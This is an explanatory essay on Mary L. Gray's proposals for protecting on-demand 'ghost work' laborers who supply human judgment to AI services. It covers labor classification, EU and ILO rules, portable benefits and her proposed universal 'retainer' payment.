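# Mary L. Gray's proposals for protecting on-demand AI workers

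## Who Mary Gray is and the problem she wants to solve

Mary L. Gray is an American anthropologist who studies the workers behind services that look automatic. They label images, check search results, transcribe audio or review flagged posts for a small fee per task. She and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri named this labor "ghost work" in their 2019 book of that title. Since 2015 she has argued that health cover, paid leave and other protections should no longer depend on holding a full-time job. She made nearly all of these arguments while employed by Microsoft. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard institute where she is a faculty associate, she spent more than a decade at Microsoft Research before founding The Resolve Institute, an independent research organization. In *Status Update*, Gray (2026) announced that she would remain a Senior Fellow at Microsoft's AI Economy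 Institute.

On-demand work is work that a company offers, assigns and pays for task by task through software. It becomes ghost work when the worker is hidden and unprotected. Gray told the Council on Foreign Relations that the term "ghost work" refers to "not the work itself, but the work conditions", so captioning a video can be ghost work on one website and a decent job on another.

### Riyaz Khan's account

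In *Your job is about to get 'taskified'*, a Los Angeles Times op-ed published on January 10, 2016, Gray described Riyaz Khan, a 35-year-old from a small town in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Khan had spent three years finding work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses post small online jobs. On good days he made $40 in ten hours. Gray puts that at more than 100 times what neighboring farmers earned, which is hard to believe because it would mean a farmer made under 40 cents a day. Still, the money was good by local standards, and Khan soon found more tasks than he could finish. He hired locals to work with him out of his living room. He helped them open accounts, taught them to work quickly and chose tasks to suit each of them, for a cut of their pay. They called themselves Team Genius.

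Then members of the team began to lose their accounts, and eventually Khan lost his, which held two months of earnings. Amazon wrote that it had closed the account over a violation of its Participation Agreement, would not reopen it and would keep any money left in it. It did not name the violation. Khan sent several messages and got automatic replies and a reference to a clause that lets Amazon suspend a payment account "for any reason in our sole discretion". Six months later his final pay arrived, again without explanation. Other members of the team never got theirs.

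Gray suspects that the team's members know which rules they broke. She mentions that workers in both India and the United States commonly break the rules by using software to accept tasks automatically or by transferring an account to someone else. Irani (2026), in *Algorithms of Suspicion*, offers a reason for some of this rule-breaking. Amazon rejects some applicants without telling them why, and Indian workers who cannot get an account sometimes share one, use it around the clock and split the pay.

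Irani, who works with the worker advocacy group Turkopticon, also describes a mother and son whom Amazon suspended because they had logged in from the same house. Amazon restored the accounts after Turkopticon stepped in, and gave the mother a $10 gift card for two weeks of lost earnings. The logins of a whole team in one living room might have looked much the same to Amazon's software, whether or not the team had done anything wrong. But Gray's complaint doesn't depend on the team's innocence, because Amazon could have had good grounds to close the accounts and still have owed the team for completed tasks.

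Khan's losses may be unusually large, but other gig workers also go unpaid. *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (Gray and Suri, 2019) reports that in a 2016 national survey Gray and Suri ran with the Pew Research Center, 30 percent of American gig workers said they had not been paid at least once. A single rejected task would be enough to put someone in that group.

### How on-demand work is organized

The requester is the firm or person that posts tasks and pays for them. The platform is the company whose software matches requesters with workers, as Amazon does with Mechanical Turk. Requesters connect to the platform through an application programming interface (API), a fixed list of instructions that one program will accept from another. Gray and Suri (2019) explain in *Ghost Work* that Amazon's API was new because it let a programmer call on a person in the middle of a computer program and pay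 that person automatically.

Irani outlines how a job on Mechanical Turk works. The requester cuts the job into short web forms. On one form, a worker might judge whether a "Lamy Safari Pen" and a "Lamy Safari Fountain Pen" are the same product. Amazon built the system to answer this kind of question for its own store. The requester sets a price per form and decides which workers may see it, filtering them by country, test results and the share of their past tasks that requesters have approved. A requester can recruit thousands of people this way within hours.

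Nobody can read that many answers, so software does much of the checking. Some requesters slip in questions they already know the answer to. Others give the same question to several workers and treat the majority's answer as correct. Workers are paid only for approved answers, and each rejection also lowers their approval rating, which can shut them out of later tasks. Honest workers can fail these checks. After a scare in 2018 about automated answers, the research firm CloudResearch found that many of the odd responses came from real workers, often in South Asia. These workers did badly on questions that assumed American knowledge but did better than Americans on questions suited to their own knowledge.

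Gray and Suri use an imagined case to show what this is like for the worker. An Uber driver in Chicago has shaved off his beard, so his morning selfie no longer matches the photo on file. Uber's software flags the account and sends the two pictures through another company, CrowdFlower, to a woman at her kitchen table in Hyderabad. She must decide whether they show the same man before a timer runs out. If she is too slow or her answer is rejected, she earns nothing and has no real way to complain. The passenger and the driver never learn that she exists. Gray and Suri estimate that about one in 100 Uber pickups in the United States involves such a check, or roughly 13,000 a day.

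Instead of an employment contract, on-demand workers accept a user agreement, the kind people click through when they install software. It treats them as users or customers of the platform. Gray calls these agreements "the default labor laws" of the business, since no other rules determine when, or whether, a worker gets paid.

The usual rules don't apply because United States law gives most labor protections only to employees. Most employees have a right to the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and to extra pay for overtime. Their employers pay half of their Social Security and Medicare taxes, as well as unemployment insurance and workers' compensation, which covers injuries on the job. Since 1935 most private-sector employees have also had the right to form a union and bargain collectively, though Congress left out farm and domestic workers. An independent contractor gets almost none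 of this. The law treats a contractor as a small business that sets its own prices, pays both halves of the payroll tax, buys its own insurance and goes to court if a client doesn't pay. Health insurance and retirement plans also go mostly to employees, partly by law and partly by custom.

The line between contractor and employee is worth a lot of money, as Microsoft itself found out. Gray and Suri recount that in the late 1980s the company kept temporary workers for years on the same duties as its permanent staff. After an audit, the IRS decided that about 600 of Microsoft's contractors were really employees. A group of temporary workers sued for benefits in 1992, and in 2000 the company settled with roughly 8,000 workers for $97 million. Someone who does tasks for dozens of requesters in a week is much harder to classify than those workers, who worked for one firm under its managers.

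The minimum wage alone would make a big difference to such workers in the United States. According to Gray and Suri, only 4 percent of people on Mechanical Turk earn more than $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum. Joan, a worker in Houston who looks after her elderly mother, makes about $40 in a ten-hour day. Khan makes the same on a good day, but Joan has to pay Texas prices. Being classified as an employee under American law would do little for Khan, because federal wage law does not cover work done in India. That is one reason to look beyond the question of who counts as an employee.

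### The study behind *Ghost Work*

Gray and Suri spent five years on their research, starting in 2013. They and their team conducted more than 200 interviews and collected tens of thousands of survey responses from workers in the United States and India, the two countries with the largest pools of on-demand labor. They watched people work at home, ran dozens of behavioral experiments and mapped the social networks among workers. They also talked to the engineers and founders who built the platforms, and to people who used the platforms to hire workers.

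Gray and Suri looked closely at four platforms. Mechanical Turk was one of the first open to the public and became a model for others. The Universal Human Relevance System, or UHRS, is Microsoft's in-house equivalent, and they use it to represent the internal platforms of large technology companies. LeadGenius is a start-up that finds sales contacts for businesses. Amara is a nonprofit site for captioning and translating video. They included the last two partly as examples of better treatment of workers.

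Microsoft ran one of the four platforms and employed both Gray and her coauthor while they studied it for the book. This probably gave them access to a system that outsiders rarely see. It also means that Gray was writing about what her own employer should owe the people whose labor it bought. Readers may want to keep that in mind when she prefers one remedy to another, although some of her ideas, such as higher corporate taxes, are unlikely to have pleased the company.

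Gray and Suri argue that their findings should hold across the on-demand economy because the four businesses they studied are so different. That inference is fair for work done at a keyboard, but less so for driving or delivery, which none of the four platforms sells. Matt Bodie, a law professor who reviewed the book for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, noticed that it sometimes defines its subject to include all sorts of platform workers, though it focuses on the unseen people who supply human judgment to AI systems. The difference matters for policy because a rule that suits an Uber driver in one city may not suit a photo checker with clients on three continents.

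The size of the workforce is uncertain for the same reason. Gray and Suri favor a Pew estimate of about 20 million American adults, but that figure includes people who did their tasks offline. The JPMorgan Chase Institute counted 10.73 million who had worked through an online platform at least once between 2015 and 2016. The Economic Policy Institute, using mainly data on Uber drivers, estimated 1.25 to 2.5 million.

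The study has stronger evidence about why people do this work. Depending on the platform, between 46 and 71 percent of those surveyed gave money as their main reason. The rest mostly wanted to learn something, use their free time or be their own boss. Lakshya, an engineer in Delhi who was paralyzed from the waist down in an accident, turned to UHRS, where nobody could see his disability, after a year of rejections from employers. Carmela, a choreographer in Chicago, could earn more per hour promoting brands at events, but captioning for Amara let her travel. Others had worse experiences. Justin, a stay-at-home father, quit Mechanical Turk within about a month and called it exploitative.

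Many of the people Gray and Suri met were choosing between ghost work and a service job with low pay and unpredictable shifts, and they put up with ghost work because the alternative was so poor. Gray and Suri therefore don't read the happier stories as praise for the platforms. But those stories are why Gray doesn't simply want to turn everyone into a conventional employee. She wants to find a way to give these workers pay and benefits they can count on without taking away their control over their hours.

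Her case for doing so also rests on what she and Suri call the paradox of automation's last mile. The last mile is the part of a job that software still cannot do without a person. As engineers automate one such part, they think of new uses for AI that again need human help, so this kind of work may never run out. On this view, on-demand workers are a lasting part of the economy, and protecting them is more than a temporary measure.

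### Where she made her proposals

Gray has set out her remedies over about ten years, mostly in short pieces for general readers:

- August 21, 2015: Gray (2015), in *The Future of Work*, an essay for the magazine Pacific Standard, after an earlier version on Bloomberg View. Basic income, health benefits separate from any job, a portable record of reputation, penalties for non-payment.
- January 10, 2016: the Los Angeles Times op-ed about Khan. Portable benefits, basic income, paid leave, a move beyond the divide between full-time and freelance work.
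- May 2019: "The Task at Hand", the conclusion of *Ghost Work*. In their reader's guide, Gray and Suri summarize it as a call for a safety net detached from hours and workplaces, and for workers' control over their own reputations. Bodie's review for Jotwell adds a new definition of employment, a "good work code" and a role for unions or similar bodies. Gray took the book on tour as well, with the talk *Ghost Work* (2019) at the research institute Data & Society on May 8.
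- Undated, online by December 2025: Gray, in *The Future of Workers and AI*, an essay for the Aspen Institute. Workers' control of the data that their work produces, and the right to bargain over it. This one concerns workplaces in general, not only on-demand work.

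## Replacing the divide between employees and contractors

In her 2016 op-ed, Gray wrote that classifying on-demand workers as employees would not be enough to protect them. She wanted governments to move beyond the "fulltime-freelance divide". She argued that businesses and their customers now expect a workforce that is ready at all hours, and that people can only be that available if their health care, leave and income continue between jobs.

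Gray put it more strongly three years later, in a May 2019 talk at Data & Society recorded as *Databite No. 119*, where she said she would like to "completely blow up employment classification as we know it".

Gray draws part of her argument from history. In the early textile industry, farm families sewed on the buttons and bows that machines could not attach. During the Cold War, many of the women who did calculations for NASA worked on contract and could lose their positions when they married. Gray thinks employers gave contract work to people they saw as replaceable, however important the work was. She adds that few people worldwide have ever had a full-time job with benefits. She would base the rules on contingent workers rather than full-time employees, and write them as if anyone might become a contingent worker.

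Gray calls the pool of available workers a "labor commons". Every company can draw on it, so she argues that all should help keep it healthy. An audience member asked how national laws could keep up with global firms. Gray answered that countries already regulate multinationals, and that the United States and the European Union should be the first to adopt a new classification under which "Everybody gets Basics". Good workers could still earn extras.

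She also argues, more practically, that the present line discourages companies from treating contractors well. In *Remote work models with Microsoft's Researcher Mary L. Gray*, a podcast interview for the recruitment agency DistantJob, she said that a platform takes a legal risk if it helps its workers meet each other or points them to training, because it may start to look like their employer. Gray said in the talk that LeadGenius, one of the better companies in her study, knew it could not run its business in the United States without becoming a formal employer, so it moved almost all of its workforce abroad. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to extend employee status one country at a time, because companies can have photos labeled almost anywhere, unlike ride-hailing, which needs local drivers.

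### Who does the work

Gray's main evidence is how work was divided among workers on the platforms she and Suri studied. A small "always on" group, between 10 and 20 percent of workers depending on the platform, does most of the tasks. Another 20 to 30 percent are regulars, who have learned how to earn money on the platform and take tasks when it suits them. About 70 percent try the work and leave. These figures are rough, since the higher ones add up to more than 100 percent. In the DistantJob interview, Gray put the always-on group at about 10 percent and said that the regulars were often stay-at-home parents with two or three hours to spare.

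Gray argues that platforms need always-on workers, regulars, and even people who soon leave. The regulars fill in when an always-on worker takes a break. Those who soon leave still let a platform advertise 500,000 workers, much as Uber passengers are more willing to wait when they see cars on the map. A platform with only a fixed core of workers on shifts would lose these advantages and would in effect return to full-time employment.

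Gray says shifts would not suit the many workers who chose on-demand work for control over their time. She asked her audience to stop calling this "flexibility", because many of these workers are fitting paid work around children, elderly parents or another job. She concludes that full-time status fits neither the platforms nor much of the workforce.

An employee doesn't have to work full time. Someone who works two hours a week in a shop can be an employee, with a right to the minimum wage for those hours. Levine (2025), in *Gig-Economy Myths and Missteps*, an essay for the Yale Law Journal Forum, gives many examples of employees with irregular work. Union hiring halls sent construction and shipping workers to one short job after another. A musician with a chair in a Broadway show can send a substitute up to half the time, and the substitute is an employee too. Employers can pay employees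 by the piece, as long as the pay reaches the minimum wage. When Lyft told a federal court that employee status would mean rigid shifts, the judge called the argument "a red herring", because employers are free to let employees choose their own hours.

Gray's figures could even support the opposite policy. If a small group does most of the tasks, employee status might suit that group. Levine cites a similar estimate, that full-time workers do at least half of the work on gig platforms. People who leave after two tasks would neither gain nor lose much from employee status. Gray also says that many of them felt isolated and left without finding the forums where workers help each other, so we can't tell from their leaving what hours they would have wanted under better conditions.

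Her inference is stronger for benefits. Levine notes that a third of part-time workers in the private sector have no paid leave. Someone who labeled photos for five hours a week as an employee would gain a minimum wage and the right to join a union, but probably not the benefits Gray cares about most, such as health insurance or a pension.

Gray also has a point about waiting time. Employers generally have to pay employees who are waiting for work, and a platform that had to do this would be unlikely to keep a huge idle crowd. New York City took a similar approach by basing drivers' minimum pay on all their working time, including the wait between rides. Uber and Lyft responded by locking drivers out of their apps at irregular hours. Levine blames the drivers' contractor status, which left them with no recourse. But an employer would have the same reason to limit who could log in, and the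 parent with two free hours might be among the first to lose access. It would also be hard to say which company should pay a labeler who is waiting for tasks on three websites at once.

### What the new category would be

Gray has said much more about what is wrong with the old categories than about what should replace them. In his 2019 review for Jotwell, Bodie found the book vague about its new classification, except that it should not focus on full-time work, and called the superficiality "frustrating". The talk doesn't specify who would owe the basics to a worker with forty clients, or whether one completed task would be enough to qualify.

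Bodie suggests a better starting point in the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage law of 1938, which defines employment to include work that a company will "suffer or permit". "Suffer" here means "tolerate", so a company may owe wages to someone it never formally hired if it let the person work. Bodie mentions the phrase only briefly, and also criticizes the book's legal history, which confuses this law with rules about unions.

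The phrase suits ghost work well, because a requester that accepts an answer from a stranger working at home has permitted the work, whatever the user agreement calls the stranger. Levine says that Congress passed the law partly because of the situation of women who assembled clothes, jewelry and toys at home, often for full-time hours and "starvation wages". People who label photos at home for a few cents each are in much the same position today.

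However, courts decide whom the phrase covers by looking at the "economic reality" of the relationship, including how much control the company has, how permanent the arrangement is and whether the worker is really running a business, so not everyone who does a useful task qualifies. A labeler who works for forty requesters in a day may well depend on the platform even if she doesn't depend on any one of them, so Bodie's starting point would help her most if courts treated the platform as her employer.

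### The case for employee status

Levine mainly criticizes the third category, a legal status between employee and contractor that carries only some of an employee's protections. Companies like the idea because firms that treat employees as contractors can save up to 30 percent of their labor costs, and a third category lets them keep much of that saving legally. Uber's chief executive defended the approach in 2020 by calling the current employment system "outdated and unfair". Gray might agree with that description, but she wants a very different remedy.

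Under the existing test, a company that controls its workers closely is more likely to count as their employer. A third-category law fixes the workers' status in advance, so the company can tighten its control without owing them anything more. Such laws also tend to count only active time, when a driver has a passenger or a delivery. Under that rule, a data labeler would not be paid for time spent looking for tasks, which takes up much of the day.

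Even the bargaining rights can exclude some workers. In 2024 Massachusetts voters approved a measure that lets a drivers' organization become the sole bargaining representative once it has signatures from a quarter of active drivers. A driver counts as active only after completing more than the median number of rides over six months, which excludes about half of drivers. A similar rule for online tasks would exclude most of the people in Gray's figures.

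Levine would rather give employees the freedom that contractors are supposed to have. Some cities already require employers to announce schedules in advance and pay for late changes. New Hampshire and Vermont protect employees who ask for different hours. These laws have passed in places where attempts to reclassify gig workers have failed. But they mostly protect people from sudden schedule changes by an employer, and a right to ask for other hours is much weaker than being able to log in at any hour.

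Reddy (2026) defends employment for a different reason in *Coworkers, Not Contractors*, a July brief for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Governments could deliver benefits without tying them to jobs, but Reddy thinks how people work would still matter, because lasting employment also gives them relationships they can't easily get from a series of short contracts. Adults make friends at work more than anywhere else, and trust takes time to build. On-demand nurses arrive without knowing the patients or the team, and research links this lack of continuity to medical errors. Reddy agrees with Gray that the 40-hour week fits modern families badly, but would shorten it and keep the employment relationship.

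This challenges Gray because her floor could pay for everyone's health care and still leave them working alone. Her own research partly answers this. Workers on Mechanical Turk found each other through forums, and in the DistantJob interview she said that those who joined such groups got more jobs and better rates. They did this without an employer, but the platforms gave them little help and most workers never managed it. Some of the women she interviewed had turned to online work to escape sexual harassment that their workplaces did nothing about. Reddy accepts that a bad job can isolate people, and says the benefits of a job depend on how employers treat workers. The nursing example is also stronger than one about photo labeling would be, because a labeler has no patient to get to know.

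Gray's universal floor would give basics to everyone, including full-time employees, and nobody would have to give up a claim to get them. A third-category law gives one group part of what employees get and closes off its claim to the rest. If a firm owed the same basics for every worker, it couldn't avoid them by calling someone a contractor.

Levine's objection still applies to whatever the floor leaves out, such as overtime pay and the right to bargain collectively. If Gray's proposal abolished classification and guaranteed only health care, leave and a modest income, companies would have far fewer duties to employees than they do now. If the floor were added beneath the existing categories, employees would keep their current protections, but courts would still need to decide who is an employee. Gray hasn't made clear which she wants. The second option is less dramatic than her language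 in the talk but much easier to defend.

### California, Europe and the ILO

California tried to classify more workers as employees. Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), passed in 2019, presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company can prove that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. Gig companies then spent about $220 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure to keep app-based drivers as contractors with a pay guarantee and health stipends. It passed in 2020 with 58 percent of the vote.

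Levine writes that drivers ended up with $5.64 an hour instead of the promised $15.60, but the lower figure is a forecast from a Berkeley study dated October 2019, a year before the vote. Levine has better evidence on benefits and enforcement. Only 15 percent of drivers could claim benefits such as the stipends, according to the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights. The news site CalMatters reported in 2024 that nobody was enforcing the law. Proposition 22 still governed drivers' status when Levine wrote in January 2025, and California's lawmakers need a seven-eighths vote to repeal it.

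Proposition 22 applies to drivers, so someone who labels data at home in California would be covered by AB5's test instead. She would have a good case that she is an employee of a company that sells labeled data, because labeling is the company's usual business and she probably has no labeling firm of her own. A university that posts one survey could more easily show that the work was outside its usual business. Even a worker with a good case might never reach court, because many platforms make workers agree to private arbitration.

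The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, also starts from a presumption. The blog post *Zero for 27* by Thoughts of a European (2026) explains that the law presumes employment if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, and the platform then has to prove otherwise. Workers can also have a human review important automated decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

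Each member state had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into its own law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done this. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, gave the final count as four out of 27. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is tagged with the other three in a Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Unions warn that some of the remaining countries plan to use the new rules to weaken their existing labor laws.

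The directive covers more than drivers and couriers, so it should apply to a data labeler in Milan. Whether she counts as an employee would depend on how much the platform directs her work. A platform that assigns tasks, times them and scores the answers is clearly directing her. Amazon could argue that requesters do most of the directing on Mechanical Turk, because they set the price and reject the work. The directive would not protect a labeler in Hyderabad, even if her client were in Milan.

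The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labor standards, has come closest to Gray's idea. On June 12, 2026, its annual conference adopted Convention 193, on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. Vogt, a labor lawyer at the Solidarity Center, reports that the United States and New Zealand were the only governments to vote against it.

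The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers platform workers whatever their legal status, and whether they work online or in a particular place. It therefore covers a person who labels data from home, unless her government uses a clause that lets it exclude "limited categories" of workers. She would have a right to be paid in full and on time. If software closed her account or withheld her pay, she could ask for what Khan needed, a written explanation and a review with some human involvement.

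The convention is weakest on pay. It guarantees the minimum wage only to employees and merely calls on governments to consider extending it to everyone else. That is a large omission for Mechanical Turk workers, nearly all of whom earn less than the American minimum. The convention does require governments to ensure that workers are classified correctly. Vogt thinks this duty strongly supports a presumption of employment like Europe's. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection* expresses less confidence, because the convention's article on classification leaves so much room for national interpretation.

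The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't be in force anywhere before June 2027. The United States seems unlikely to join after voting no, but that would not necessarily exclude Indians who work for American clients. Under the ILO text, the law of the country where the work is done should preferably govern a worker's terms. A labeler in Andhra Pradesh would need India to ratify the convention and then enforce it against an American platform.

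## Benefits and a basic income that belong to the worker

Gray thinks the companies that use on-demand workers should pay for their health care and time off, whatever the workers' legal status and even if a company uses a given worker only once. She wants to protect the labor commons, the shared pool of available workers. In her 2019 talk she cited the "tragedy of the commons", in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from grazing more animals and nobody looks after the grass. She argued that companies will deplete the pool of workers in the same way unless they help keep people healthy and trained.

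In Gray's view, a company gains from the finished task and also from the people who were waiting and didn't get the job. In the DistantJob interview, the host recalled a dental clinic whose owner wouldn't add treatment rooms because an empty room cost him money, while patients in the waiting room cost him nothing. On a platform, the workers wait and bear the cost. Gray replied that everyone who makes money from a person's labor should pay something beyond the fee, to "underwrite" the return of that worker or of "somebody like you". The payment would also cover people who do only a task or two, since they help make the pool look large.

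The pasture comparison is only partly right. Platforms lose most of their recruits but keep operating because new people keep signing up. Gray says that health care for all "makes business sense", but a single company that paid for it would bear the whole cost while its competitors hired the same healthy workers. That is a good reason to require all companies to pay, and Gray doesn't expect them to do so voluntarily. She also argues from fairness, and that argument holds even if platforms never run short of workers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Mary Gray on the need for a better social contract* (2019) quotes her as saying that companies benefit from this work and so must "pay their fair share" to support people's availability.

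### What she would provide

Gray told MIT Technology Review that people in this economy need health care, paid time off, healthy co-working spaces, a network of colleagues and continuing education. She wants Americans to stop trying to get these "through a work site". In the DistantJob interview, she named retirement, which isn't on that list, among the arrangements that still assume a worker on a factory shift. A retirement account can already follow a person from job to job, but on-demand workers lack an employer who pays into it.

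Gray's most urgent demand is universal health care. At a bookstore event described by Harvard Law School, she urged employees of the big technology companies to press for it. According to Gray and Suri, only 52 percent of American employers sponsor any workplace benefits, so the present system fails many conventional employees too. Universal coverage suits task work because nobody has to work out what each of a worker's forty clients owes. It also continues when the worker is too ill to work. But an American system would not cover Kala, a mother of two in Bangalore who checks text for adult content through Microsoft's platform.

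Paid leave is harder to define for someone without a boss. Joan, the Houston worker who looks after her mother, can take a day off whenever she likes, but she earns nothing that day. Paid leave for her would have to replace lost earnings, and some rule would have to set the amount.

Gray argues for continuing education because everyone she interviewed was using online resources to prepare for the next project. Yet almost 70 percent of workers on Mechanical Turk and more than 85 percent on Microsoft's UHRS already have at least a bachelor's degree. Often they need another course less than they need paid time to learn. Gray and Suri describe how Justin, the stay-at-home father who later quit, had to label pictures of "camelback couches" without knowing what they were. He spent an "enormous amount of time", all of it unpaid, looking up such terms on Google. Other workers learned from the tasks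 themselves. Gowri, a 23-year-old in the Indian town of Erode, used Mechanical Turk to practice typing and English in the hope of getting a job in finance.

Gray based her proposal for public co-working space on the home offices she saw during her research. She argued in the talk that workplace safety rules exist to prevent public health crises, and that people working at home without proper equipment are now in such a crisis. She suggested that every municipality could open a place where these workers can relieve their backs and necks.

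Gray gave no injury figures, so "crisis" may be too strong. Many of the people in her book also work at home because they can't easily leave. Joan looks after her mother, Kala fits tasks between cooking and her children's homework, and Lakshya, the paralyzed engineer in Delhi, rarely goes out. A good chair and desk at home might help them more than a co-working space. Gray could have stressed other advantages of co-working spaces. Monsoon storms often cut the power for workers in India, and an office with a generator would let them keep earning. Isolated beginners would also meet people who know which tasks pay.

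### The retainer

Gray's most ambitious proposal is a base payment to every working-age adult. She calls it a retainer, a word that usually means a fee that keeps a lawyer available to a client. She said in the talk that the payment would free people from worrying about paid leave or unemployment. They could stop work to have children or care for someone, and afford to come back later.

She contrasts this with the usual case for a universal basic income, which she thinks treats recipients as "poor souls who can't outrun the robots". In her view the economy is moving toward services and care, so it will need people's judgment and creativity, and the retainer would pay them for being available. Her 2015 essay didn't draw this distinction and asked for "a basic income". Bodie's review for Jotwell describes the book as proposing either public benefits or a universal basic income.

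In practice, Gray's retainer would be nearly the same as a basic income, except that it has an upper age limit. A lawyer on retainer has to answer the client's calls, but Gray attaches no such duty to the payment she proposes. People would get it even if they never logged in to a platform. A government could add a test of availability, but it would then have to decide whether Joan is available while she takes her mother to the doctor.

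That age limit accounts for any difference in cost. Gray named no figure in the talk, but at $500 a month, chosen only for illustration, the retainer would cost about $1.2 trillion a year for the roughly 200 million people of working age in the United States. Paying the same amount to all 265 million or so adults would cost about $1.6 trillion. Governments could recover some of the money by cutting other programs, whether they called the payment a retainer or a basic income, but the cuts might hurt people. State unemployment benefits averaged $387 a week in 2020, so someone who lost a job would be worse off if $500 a month replaced them.

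In a 2020 TED talk, Gray tied economic recovery to essential benefits for all workers (Berkman Klein Center, 2020). That year, the United States came close to testing whether a basic income would make people stop working. Strauss (2024) recounts in *What Work Means* that Congress opened unemployment benefits to freelancers and gig workers, who normally get none, and added $600 a week for everyone on benefits until the end of July. About three-quarters of recipients could then receive more than they had earned at work. Even so, half of those who received the supplement went back to work before it expired, and several economic analyses found that it had only a small effect on people's return to work. Strauss argues that people also work because they want to feel useful, have company and give their days some structure.

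This is encouraging for Gray, but those workers knew that the extra money would soon end, and some may have gone back early to keep a lasting job. A permanent payment could have a larger effect. But people would keep a retainer when they started work, unlike unemployment benefits, so it would give them less reason to stay at home.

A retainer might also raise what tasks pay, because another $500 a month would let Joan turn down the worst offers and requesters might have to offer more. But Gray and Suri observe that requesters can often find workers who will do a task for less. People in countries without a retainer would still compete for the same tasks, so the payment might help Joan with her rent without raising the price of labeling a picture.

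The choice of justification still matters politically, because voters who dislike welfare may accept payment for being ready to work. The same reasoning is harder to apply to people who are too ill to work and have no availability to offer. It is also hard to reconcile with Gray's other remarks at the talk. She praised Kathi Weeks, a theorist who questions whether paid work should be at the center of life, and said people should stop letting work define them, yet the retainer would pay every adult as a potential worker.

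### Who would pay

In the 2015 essay, Gray suggested profit-sharing, higher corporate taxes and higher capital gains taxes on investments in the companies that benefit, but she gave no rates. The federal corporate income tax raised about $530 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. Even if companies did nothing to avoid the tax, the extra revenue from doubling it would cover less than half of the $1.2 trillion retainer. Leave and training for on-demand workers alone would cost far less.

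Profit-sharing is difficult because a start-up may use thousands of workers and make no profit to share. It is also impossible to calculate how much any one labeled picture contributes to the products that earn Microsoft most of its money. A capital gains tax aimed at "these companies" would need a legal definition of which companies it covered.

A charge on each task would be easier to collect, and it is close to the arrangement Gray described in the DistantJob interview, in which everyone who profits along the chain contributes. Amazon already adds a fee to what requesters pay. Gray and Suri report that 10 percent of requesters post 98 to 99 percent of the tasks on Mechanical Turk, so most of the money would come from a fairly small group. Some requesters would probably respond by offering less for each task, which would leave workers paying for part of their own benefits.

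A task charge could also send money to workers abroad. Gray said in the talk that multinationals already move money around the world, and she sees no reason they couldn't distribute it more fairly. An American company could pay into an account for a worker in Bangalore as easily as it pays her for a task, whereas Congress is much less likely to spend corporate tax revenue on her health care.

### Three meanings of "portable benefits"

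The phrase "portable benefits" covers very different arrangements. One is universal public benefits, which taxes fund and everyone receives. The health care and retainer Gray proposes are of this kind, and they are the only benefits fully "detached," as she and Suri put it, from the hours and places people work.

Pro-rated accounts depend on a law requiring each company to pay into a worker's account in proportion to the work it buys. A client who buys one hour might owe a fortieth of a full-time week's contribution. This would suit Mechanical Turk, where 75 percent of workers also use other platforms. But contributions would cover only completed work, so someone who spends all day looking for tasks and finds none would get nothing, even though Gray says companies should pay workers for being available.

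With voluntary company accounts, the company decides whether to contribute and how much. Gray didn't ask for this arrangement, and she told DistantJob that market solutions have never moved such costs from workers back to businesses.

Recent American legislation has nevertheless favored voluntary benefits. Utah passed a law in 2023 under which a company's contributions to a contractor's benefits don't count as evidence that the contractor is an employee. In 2025, Alabama and Tennessee passed laws to encourage voluntary benefit accounts. Senator Bill Cassidy's Unlocking Benefits for Independent Workers Act, introduced in July 2025, would apply Utah's approach at the federal level. In a Pennsylvania pilot begun in 2024, the delivery company DoorDash offered eligible couriers contributions worth 4 percent of their earnings before tips.

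Contributions at such a rate might buy Joan very little. If she worked twenty of her ten-hour, $40 days a month and requesters contributed 4 percent, she would earn $800 and $32 would go into her account. KFF, a health policy research organization, put the average premium for single health cover through an employer at $9,325 in 2025, or about $777 a month. Her $32 would pay for little more than a day of that cover, and the full premium would take nearly everything she earns.

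Joan might not get much public help either. If the $800 were her only income, she would be below the federal poverty line, and subsidies for private insurance generally start at that line. Texas doesn't offer Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, to most poor adults who aren't raising children. Unless Joan is old enough for Medicare or qualifies for help in some other way, she could have to pay full price for insurance because she earns too little for a subsidy. Paid leave is more realistic, since her account would receive $384 in a year, enough to replace her earnings for nine days.

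Nine days off are worth having, and supporters of voluntary accounts can fairly argue that workers would get them without waiting years for Congress or the courts. Laws like Utah's also reduce the legal risk that Gray believes keeps companies from helping contractors.

The objection is that these accounts make contractor status easier to defend. Reddy notes that advocates of gig work already present it as an improvement on "a tired and costly legal form", and a benefits account strengthens that argument. The accounts also cost companies little, since a company that contributes 4 percent keeps most of the 30 percent that Levine says it can save by using contractors.

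How much harm this does depends on what workers give up. Under Utah's law, a worker can still use other evidence to argue in court that she is an employee, whereas California's Proposition 22 tied drivers' benefits to contractor status. Joan has no employee benefits now, so an account that didn't affect her legal claims would make her slightly better off. But under a voluntary scheme, neither Amazon nor its requesters would have to offer her one.

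### If companies need fewer people

Gray's argument for paying people to be available depends on companies continuing to need them, as the paradox of automation's last mile predicts. In This Anthro Life's *The Ghost in the Machine is Not Who You Think* (2021), she said that service companies rely on people "being in the loop for a moment" and then need them to get out of the way.

Several of her examples are out of date. She and Suri wrote that a search engine needed hundreds of labeled pictures to recognize a camelback couch. In the 2019 talk she said that interpreting the action in a video was far beyond computers, and that translation software probably couldn't keep up with someone who switched between languages. Current AI models can do all of this, as well as much of the captioning and translation that Amara paid people for.

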